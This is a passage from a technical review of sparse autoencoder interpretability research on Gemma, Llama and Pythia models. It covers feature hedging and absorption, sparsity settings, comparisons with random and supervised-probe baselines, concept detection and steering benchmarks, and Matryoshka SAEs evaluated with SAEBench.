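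A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only in the positively correlated case, where the latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and clean at 0.1. In that case $f_2$ occurs alone on 7.5% of inputs, and a mixed latent activates on those inputs too. A strong penalty on these extra activations outweighs the benefit of mixing. In the hierarchical case $f_2$ never occurs alone, so there are no extra activations to penalize. In the anti-correlated case the negative component only makes the latent fire less.

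When the researchers gave the dictionary a second latent, it recovered both features in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. In these cases, correlation was a problem only when the dictionary had too few latents.

### Why mixing lowers the error

A hierarchical pair is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone with probability 0.3, both features occur together with probability 0.1, and otherwise the activation is zero. The dictionary has one latent and no bias. Its encoder and decoder are tied, meaning that they share the same direction *l* of length 1. For an activation *a*, the latent fires at $l \cdot a$ and the reconstruction is $(l \cdot a)\,l$. The squared error is then $\lVert a \rVert^2 - (l \cdot a)^2$, and its average is

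$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a \rVert^2 - l^\top M\, l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 whatever the latent does. The best direction is therefore the one that makes $l^\top M\,l$ as large as possible, which is the eigenvector of *M* with the largest eigenvalue, about 0.43. Its angle θ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ satisfies

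$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.4 - 0.1} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so θ is about 17 degrees.

| | Latent along $f_1$ | Latent tilted 17° towards $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on $f_1$ alone (30% of inputs) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Squared error on both features (10% of inputs) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Expected squared error | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Expected L1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Expected L0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The tilt causes a small error on the common input and removes more than half of a large error on the rarer one. This lowers the overall squared error, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The sparsity penalty hardly changes the result, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the tilt. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the tilt would raise the penalty by only about 0.001, while it lowers the squared error by 0.03.

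In general, the angle θ between the best direction and $f_1$ satisfies tan 2θ = twice the probability that both features occur together, divided by the probability that $f_1$ occurs alone. The angle is zero only if the features never occur together. If the probabilities in the example are swapped, so that $f_1$ occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 30%, the best direction is about 40 degrees from $f_1$, nearly halfway to $f_2$.

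The formula also agrees with the trained latent in the hierarchical experiment, where $f_1$ occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 5%. For these frequencies, the formula gives an angle of 13 degrees and an $f_2$ component 0.24 times the $f_1$ component. The researchers measured a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

### Measuring hedging without known features

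No one can check a real latent against the true features, so the researchers looked for a side effect of hedging. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the original latent.

They start with a trained dictionary of *L* latents and make two copies. One copy gains *N* new latents and the other stays as it was. Both then train further on the same text, so any systematic difference between them should come from the additions. For each old latent *i*, let $\delta_i$ be its decoder direction in the extended copy minus its decoder direction in the other. The hedging degree is

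$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\rVert\Big).$$

The first term is the length of the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the new latents. The second is the same quantity for *N* random directions, which is needed because any change, even pure noise, overlaps somewhat with any large set of directions. With *N* = 64, the number the researchers used, the projection of a random vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream onto the new latents' space would be about a sixth as long as the vector itself. A hedging degree above zero means that the old latents changed more along the new directions than they would from noise alone.

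The measure uses only decoders, which keeps absorption out of it, because absorption changes the old latent's encoder but not its decoder.

The random control is probably too lenient. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both new latents and ordinary training noise are likely to align more with the directions that vary most. The two could therefore overlap more than random directions do, even with no hedging. Directions from another trained dictionary would have been a stricter control.

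### Results on Gemma and Llama

The researchers trained their own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, mostly at layer 12, and for Llama 3.2 1B, mostly at layer 7. They trained each one on 250 million tokens of the Pile before the extension and another 250 million after it. Widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents.

Hedging fell steeply as dictionary width increased, but no dictionary was free of it. It was especially severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. Other settings mattered less than width. BatchTopK dictionaries hedged more than L1 ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty suppresses some of the mixing between positively correlated features. Very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK dictionaries, and the choice of layer made no large difference.

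The fall in hedging degree with width may be partly due to how the test works. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. In the wide dictionary, most old latents may have little to do with the 64 features the new latents learn, while thousands of other features may still lack a latent. A low hedging degree therefore does not mean that little mixing remains. The hedging degree also depends on *N*, the number of added latents. In one test, it kept rising until *N* reached about 250.

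They also added a single latent to an L1 dictionary with 8,192 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and continued training. The new latent came to fire on references to CSS style sheets in HTML. Latent 3094, which fires on the HTML attribute "rel", lost more of the new direction from its decoder than any other old latent. Web pages use "rel" mainly to link style sheets, but also for other files such as manifests. The old latent had apparently contained some of the style sheet direction because the two so often occur together. This is only one example, but under the theory, the largest loss should be in a closely related latent, and with 8,192 candidates a match this close is unlikely to be luck.

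A larger experiment on artificial data gives some further support. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the dictionaries explained more of the variance in the activations, but the latents became worse at detecting the features they matched best. Hedging would produce both changes. The loss in detection was small, although the hierarchies and the shortage of latents would have caused some hedging at every setting.

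The evidence from real language models comes from two models with at most about 2 billion parameters, and from dictionaries the researchers trained themselves. Measuring the hedging degree of a published dictionary would require training it further with extra latents, ideally on its original training text, which Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team have not released. A larger model may well represent more features, which would make a dictionary of any given width narrower relative to the number of features, but no one has measured hedging degree on a larger model.

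### How hedging differs from absorption

The same pair of features can produce either absorption or hedging. The toy model of absorption had a parent and child in the same proportions as the hierarchical hedging experiment, and the parent's latent did not fire when the child was present. With a single tied latent, the child instead makes the latent fire more strongly. In the best solution, it fires at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present.

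| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce squared error |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Encoder of the general latent | Contains a negative amount of the specific feature | Contains a positive amount of it |
| Decoder of the general latent | Correct | Mixed in the same way as the encoder |
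| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Better |

The encoder and decoder entries describe a hierarchical pair. With anti-correlated features, hedging mixes in a negative amount on both sides.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "hedging" differently, to mean a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. They argue that hedging cannot explain their results on Pythia 160M because the latents in question had a median encoder-decoder cosine similarity of 0.94. But under the original definition, hedging affects the encoder and decoder about equally, so close agreement between them does not rule it out.

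Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so it is hard to avoid both by choosing a size. Suppose a wide dictionary has an animal latent that fails to fire on dogs because a separate dog latent fires instead. A dictionary too narrow to have a dog latent cannot have this gap. But dogs still appear in the text, and adding some of the dog direction to the animal latent reduces the reconstruction error, so the latent comes to represent animals with a bias towards dogs. Widening the dictionary again removes that bias but restores the latent that can absorb dogs. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, face the same problem because their smallest subsets are in effect narrow dictionaries.

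Hedging also defeats the partial workaround for absorption, which was to measure the activation along the parent latent's decoder direction. Hedging mixes other features into that direction too. Suppose a deception latent contains a quarter as much "test report" as "deception". An honest test report would raise its value only slightly, not enough to cross a sensible threshold. But a test-report feature at four times its usual strength would look the same as deception at its usual strength. A real latent could also contain small amounts of many features, and several could be active at once. Negative components would lower the value when deception occurs in an unusual setting. The researchers suspect that hedging is one reason latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.

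### Mixing when too few latents can fire

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if its L0, the number of latents it uses at once, is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) treats this as a second form of hedging.

They built artificial data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. On average, 11 were active on each input. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 50 latents, one for each feature, and changed only the L0:

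- **At an L0 of 11,** the dictionary recovered every feature.
- **At 5,** every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.
- **At 18,** some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* gives a smaller example that shows why training blends correlated features. It has 20 features, about five of which are active at once on average. The other 19 all tend to occur with the first. When the L0 was 4, training mixed the first feature into all the other latents, so the dictionary could partly rebuild that feature without using one of its four active latents for it alone.

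To confirm that such mixtures lower the loss, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the correct dictionary for the 50 features and ran it with an L0 of only 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the mixed dictionary trained at that L0 had an error of 2.73. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the L0 is too low. When latent *i* fires on an input, feature *j* may also be present without its latent firing, because stronger latents have filled the limit. Tilting latent *i* towards feature *j* by a small amount ε then reduces the squared error on that input by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the error rises only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε the benefit is larger, so training moves away from the correct solution.

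The proof assumes a tied dictionary with no bias, where features only have to occur together sometimes for a latent to mix them. In a separate experiment with five features, mixing rose with the strength of the correlation and was zero when the features were uncorrelated. The results probably differ because an ordinary dictionary has a bias, which can supply the average amount of a feature, as it did in the independent case with one latent.

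This result undermines a standard way of comparing dictionaries. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower error at a given L0. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* applies that test to the 50-feature data at an L0 of 1. The trained dictionary's latents bear almost no relation to the true features, yet its error is far lower than the correct dictionary's. The plots still measure how much information a dictionary preserves, but when L0 is too low they cannot show which dictionary has the right directions.

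### Whether public dictionaries are too sparse

To apply the finding to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed to detect mixing without knowing the true features. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions in a dictionary. This average rises when training mixes the same common feature into many latents, because their decoder directions become more alike. In artificial data, the average was lowest at about the true L0.

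The researchers then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Average performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept, peaked near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they put the best L0 at 200–250.

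Most public dictionaries are much sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked those listed in both SAELens and Neuronpedia with a recorded L0, and most had an L0 below 100. The nominal values in Qwen-Scope and at the four densely covered layers in Gemma Scope 2 are below 200. If the estimate applied to those models, nearly all of their latents could be mixtures. Such latents would be unreliable for changing a model's behaviour, because amplifying one would amplify several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur in normal text.

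But the estimate may not apply to them, because the best L0 should depend on the training text and the width. When the researchers trained dictionaries with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some mixing remained even at that L0. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. The researchers therefore consider their measure better at ruling out values that are too low than at identifying the best one.

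A dictionary may not have a single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents for Gemma seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, as if the setting were too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU dictionaries were harmed less by a high L0, probably because each latent has its own threshold.

Earlier results also suggest caution about raising L0. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope worked best at an L0 well below 200. Those tests covered one kind of concept and different dictionaries, but they suggest that the best L0 can depend on what a researcher wants to detect. Raising *k* also made latents less reproducible on Pythia, so a higher L0 might reduce mixing but make latents depend more on the random seed. No study has yet measured both effects in the same dictionaries.

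A user can look for the warning sign in a published suite, because the similarity measure needs only the decoder weights and no training text. This works only if the suite has several L0 values at the same width, extending far enough to show where the similarity stops falling. Retraining a sparse dictionary at a higher L0 may not repair it, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that training at too low an L0 can leave a dictionary permanently stuck in a poor solution.

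## Tests against random and supervised baselines

Absorption, seed dependence and hedging would matter less if dictionaries still worked better than simpler tools. To find out, some researchers replaced part of the language model or the dictionary with random numbers and checked whether the usual scores fell. Others compared dictionaries with simpler methods on the same task.

### Dictionaries for models with random weights

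In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. If a high explanation score were good evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, latents from the random copies should have scored much lower.

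Heap and colleagues, all at the University of Bristol, sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored their automated explanations with fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored worse. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. The explanations then scored close to chance.

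This control suggests why the random models did so well. A random network scrambles a given word in much the same way each time. Suppose an input is a sparse mixture of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is mostly zeros. A random matrix *W* turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which is the same sparse mixture with new directions, so a dictionary can still find a direction for each common word. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with its initial weights, one latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Those labels describe the latents accurately, although the model had learned neither word.

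Heap and colleagues therefore fault the scores, not the dictionaries. They could still distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while in the random models most latents kept responding to one or a few. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' random-model control, most of the stable latents disappeared. An explanation score alone is weak evidence of learned structure, but dictionaries for trained models do contain something that dictionaries for random ones lack.

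### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the dictionary instead. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained ordinary dictionaries with 73,728 latents and three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
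- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. The detection columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents for a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer for which language Parisians speak.

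| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explanation scores were close too, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained dictionaries, but their significance tests only partly support this. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for one-latent detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per setting, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

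The restricted versions are less random than their names suggest. A dictionary with a frozen decoder still learns when its latents should fire, and the detection test depends only on that. A soft-frozen direction can take the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$, where *r* is the random start and *v* is any perpendicular direction learned in training. In 2,304 dimensions, *r* is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. The soft-frozen results could therefore reflect a good deal of learning, though editing still scored 0.68 when the researchers raised the minimum cosine with *r* to 0.95, which allows a much smaller contribution from *v*.

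The frozen encoder is the strictest test of whether latents have learned when to fire. When a single latent was used to detect each concept, the frozen encoder kept about three fifths of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. A benchmark that picks the best latent for each concept can select these chance matches, so its scores mean little unless compared with those of a random dictionary of the same size.

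In the same paper, the researchers also tested dictionaries on synthetic data whose true features were known, so poor results are harder to attribute to a weak benchmark. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each dictionary was given the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the trained one.

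### Probes trained on labelled examples

A supervised probe is a more practical comparison, because it is what someone monitoring a model would use if they didn't use a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The two lead researchers were at MIT, and their co-authors included Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

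To test the sparse autoencoders, the researchers trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope. The baselines used the model's activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

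With so many dictionaries to try, one could easily do best on a task by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether adding dictionary probes would help a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new test data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would have chosen a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes would have slightly lowered average test performance.

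Dictionaries gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. They also failed to beat logistic regression when the researchers gave some examples the wrong label. Dictionaries might have helped more with such poor data, since a short list of meaningful latents should give a classifier fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

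Dictionary probes also often generalized worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it never fired on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic report that dictionary probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That work had combined activations from every token in a passage. When they did the same for dictionary probes, those probes did better on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole passage, through a learned weighting of tokens. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as part of a recurring pattern in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared when the researchers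 looked hard for a strong baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training examples. The classifiers that used sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. The team cited this result and parallel work when it gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", though it released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and the MIT study, so the two are not fully independent.

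### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Many of those 113 tasks are unlike the descriptions people attach to latents. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford University, used concepts taken from such descriptions. They sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote passages that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

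The benchmark tests detection and steering. Detection means judging whether a passage contains the concept. Steering means changing the model's activations while it answers an unrelated instruction, to try to bring the concept into the answer. A language model gives the answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

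| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
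| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the gap in detection comes from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to a probe's. The dictionaries contained latents that could detect these concepts, but the published descriptions often identified the wrong ones. Detection on this benchmark is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

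Better selection of latents did not improve steering, and prompting remained far more effective. Latents did steer better than a linear probe, a supervised method that was among the best at detecting concepts. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at making the model produce it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that dictionaries are better at steering than earlier tests suggested. Instead of relying on automated descriptions, they labelled Gemma Scope latents with the tags that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They gave a latent a label such as "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They then filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best latent-label pairs from each forum. On several forums,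 these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting with the same labels still worked better.

When the researchers instead used 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, they largely reproduced the poor original result, so the improvement came mainly from selecting and labelling the latents. Because they chose the concepts to suit the latents, their result shows that some latents are good for steering, but not that a user will find a good latent for a particular concept. The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, since LoRA's score came from the original benchmark's concepts.

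### Latents that seem to detect reasoning

Both benchmarks mostly concern topics and properties of text. Safety researchers also want to find latents for processes such as reasoning. A common approach is to compare a latent's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on ordinary text, but the solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents chosen this way respond to the reasoning or to those words.

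One study examined 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and in each took the 100 latents that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. For each latent, the researchers inserted a few of the words most associated with it into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that made the latents fire, and reworded real reasoning so that they stopped firing. No latent passed all the tests.

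Their theory explains why sparse training might favour such words. Suppose a recurring word in reasoning text produces a signal along one fixed direction, while the argument, which people can express in many ways, produces a signal that varies over many directions. If the directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ/2 is 0.2, a word signal of strength 1 keeps a strength of 0.8. A varying signal of total strength 1, spread over 100 directions, has a typical strength of 0.1 along each, and the code keeps on average about 1% of that signal's squared length.

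The model is deliberately simple, and the tests are demanding. A latent for drawing conclusions might reasonably respond to a stray "therefore", and one that responds strongly to inserted words may also be somewhat sensitive to reasoning. A supervised probe trained on the same two sets of text could also learn the words instead of the reasoning, so the study is better evidence against choosing latents by comparing two sets of text than against dictionaries in particular. Still, someone who used a latent chosen this way to monitor reasoning could miss an argument in unfamiliar wording.

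### Finding concepts no one has labelled

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that nearly all these comparisons favour supervised methods by design. To train a probe, someone must name the concept and collect examples, while a dictionary lists candidate concepts even when a researcher does not yet know what to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the two can complement each other. A researcher could notice an unexpected concept in a dictionary and then train a probe to detect it reliably.

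Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two datasets by examining latents. A latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and the latent was often correct. The combined vote of three language models differed from the labels on a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked. In another dataset, meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that classified the passages well fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers then saw that the ChatGPT passages ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

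The researchers later reached both conclusions with logistic regression. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. This shows that a dictionary was not necessary, but by then the researchers knew what they were looking for, which made it easier to confirm. A fairer test would give separate teams the same flawed datasets, let only some teams use dictionaries, and count the flaws each team found.

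A dictionary's latents also come with ready-made descriptions on sites such as Neuronpedia, and a dictionary can separate several patterns that one classifier would combine. Both make dictionaries a reasonable source of hypotheses, even if a probe is the better detector afterwards.

### Whether absorption and hedging cause the poor scores

None of these studies isolated the effect of absorption or hedging, though either could have contributed to the results. Researchers could test for absorption by applying Chanin and colleagues' first-letter procedure to the examples a latent missed. The "living room" latent would be a good candidate. A latent for French text could have absorbed the concept, or the model might represent the English and French phrases differently.

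Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to indirectly testing whether less absorption makes better probes when they compared eight dictionary designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the trend was not significant, and the designs differ in too many ways to attribute any improvement to less absorption. They also found that dictionaries with a higher L0 made better probes. Less absorption or less mixing could explain this, but so could the extra information that more active latents preserve.

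There is better evidence that absorption and hedging are not the whole explanation. A classifier with 128 latents can include some that have absorbed parts of a concept, yet these classifiers still did worse than ordinary probes. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, choosing a different latent from the same dictionary closed most of the gap in detection, so the main problem there was the latents' descriptions. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the features occurred independently, so there were no hierarchies to cause absorption and no correlations to cause hedging. Three of the four designs still failed to recover most of the features, even though the dictionaries had the correct width and L0.

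## Attempts at repair and what later suites adopted

Because the training loss rewards absorption, the most direct repair is to change the loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known attempt, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. In one test it cut absorption to about a tenth of the usual level, but it also makes hedging worse. Google DeepMind later used it for Gemma Scope 2.

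### How nesting discourages absorption

An ordinary dictionary rebuilds each activation once, using all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE rebuilds it several times during training, first from a small set of latents and then from larger sets that each contain the one before. These sets are its levels. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

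$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last term only keeps latents from falling permanently silent. Versions with an L1 penalty apply it at every level too.

The extra errors discourage absorption because each inner level has to reconstruct the input without the later latents. In the toy model of absorption, the parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on another 5%. Suppose the inner level has only the parent's latent, and the outer level adds the child's. If the parent's latent fires whenever the parent is present, the inner level misses the child on 5% of inputs, and its average squared error is 0.05. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the inner level misses both features on those inputs, and its error doubles to 0.10. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so an ordinary loss does nothing to prevent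 absorption. A strong enough sparsity penalty could still favor absorption despite the inner level's added error.

Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

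### Gains and costs on Gemma 2

For a larger test, they trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The five levels contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The table compares the results at an L0 of 40 with those for BatchTopK, which selects active latents in the same way but has no inner levels.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
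| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | Standard |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption reduces the number of active latents a dictionary needs, and a dictionary without it has fewer left to reduce the error. When the researchers ran Gemma on the reconstructions, the two designs did about equally well at higher L0, so the missing variance may have little effect on the model's performance.

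Both designs were trained on the same data in the same order, so the nested loss very likely caused the drop in absorption. But the absorption test covers only first letters, and these results come from one layer of one model.

### What SAEBench measures

These comparisons used *SAEBench*, which has eight measures. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, independent researchers, led its development through the MATS research programme, with co-authors from Decode Research, University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere. Karvonen and one of the co-authors, Neel Nanda, also worked on the Matryoshka SAE, so the benchmark's favourable results for it are not fully independent.

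| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Whether the main latents for a letter miss words that a probe classifies correctly |
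| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a few latents harms the classifier for one class but not the others |

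Karvonen, Rager and their colleagues applied these tests to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better scores on the other measures. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs for reconstruction at an L0 below 100, but at an L0 between about 40 and 200 they scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and explanation scores generally improved. Absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

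Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than other designs, and their lead on SCR did not extend to Pythia. The researchers suspect that Pythia is too small to represent concepts like professions strongly enough for the test to work.

Chanin's 2026 audit has since cast doubt on SCR and TPP. When 500 latents were deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made dictionaries worse. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores at the usual setting barely correlated with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, which the audit did not examine, and on RAVEL and sparse probing, which held up better than SCR and TPP.

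The audit also shows how hard it is to verify small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, changing only how many inner levels the training sampled at each step. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each variant only once could easily adopt a change that has no effect.

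### Why inner levels hedge

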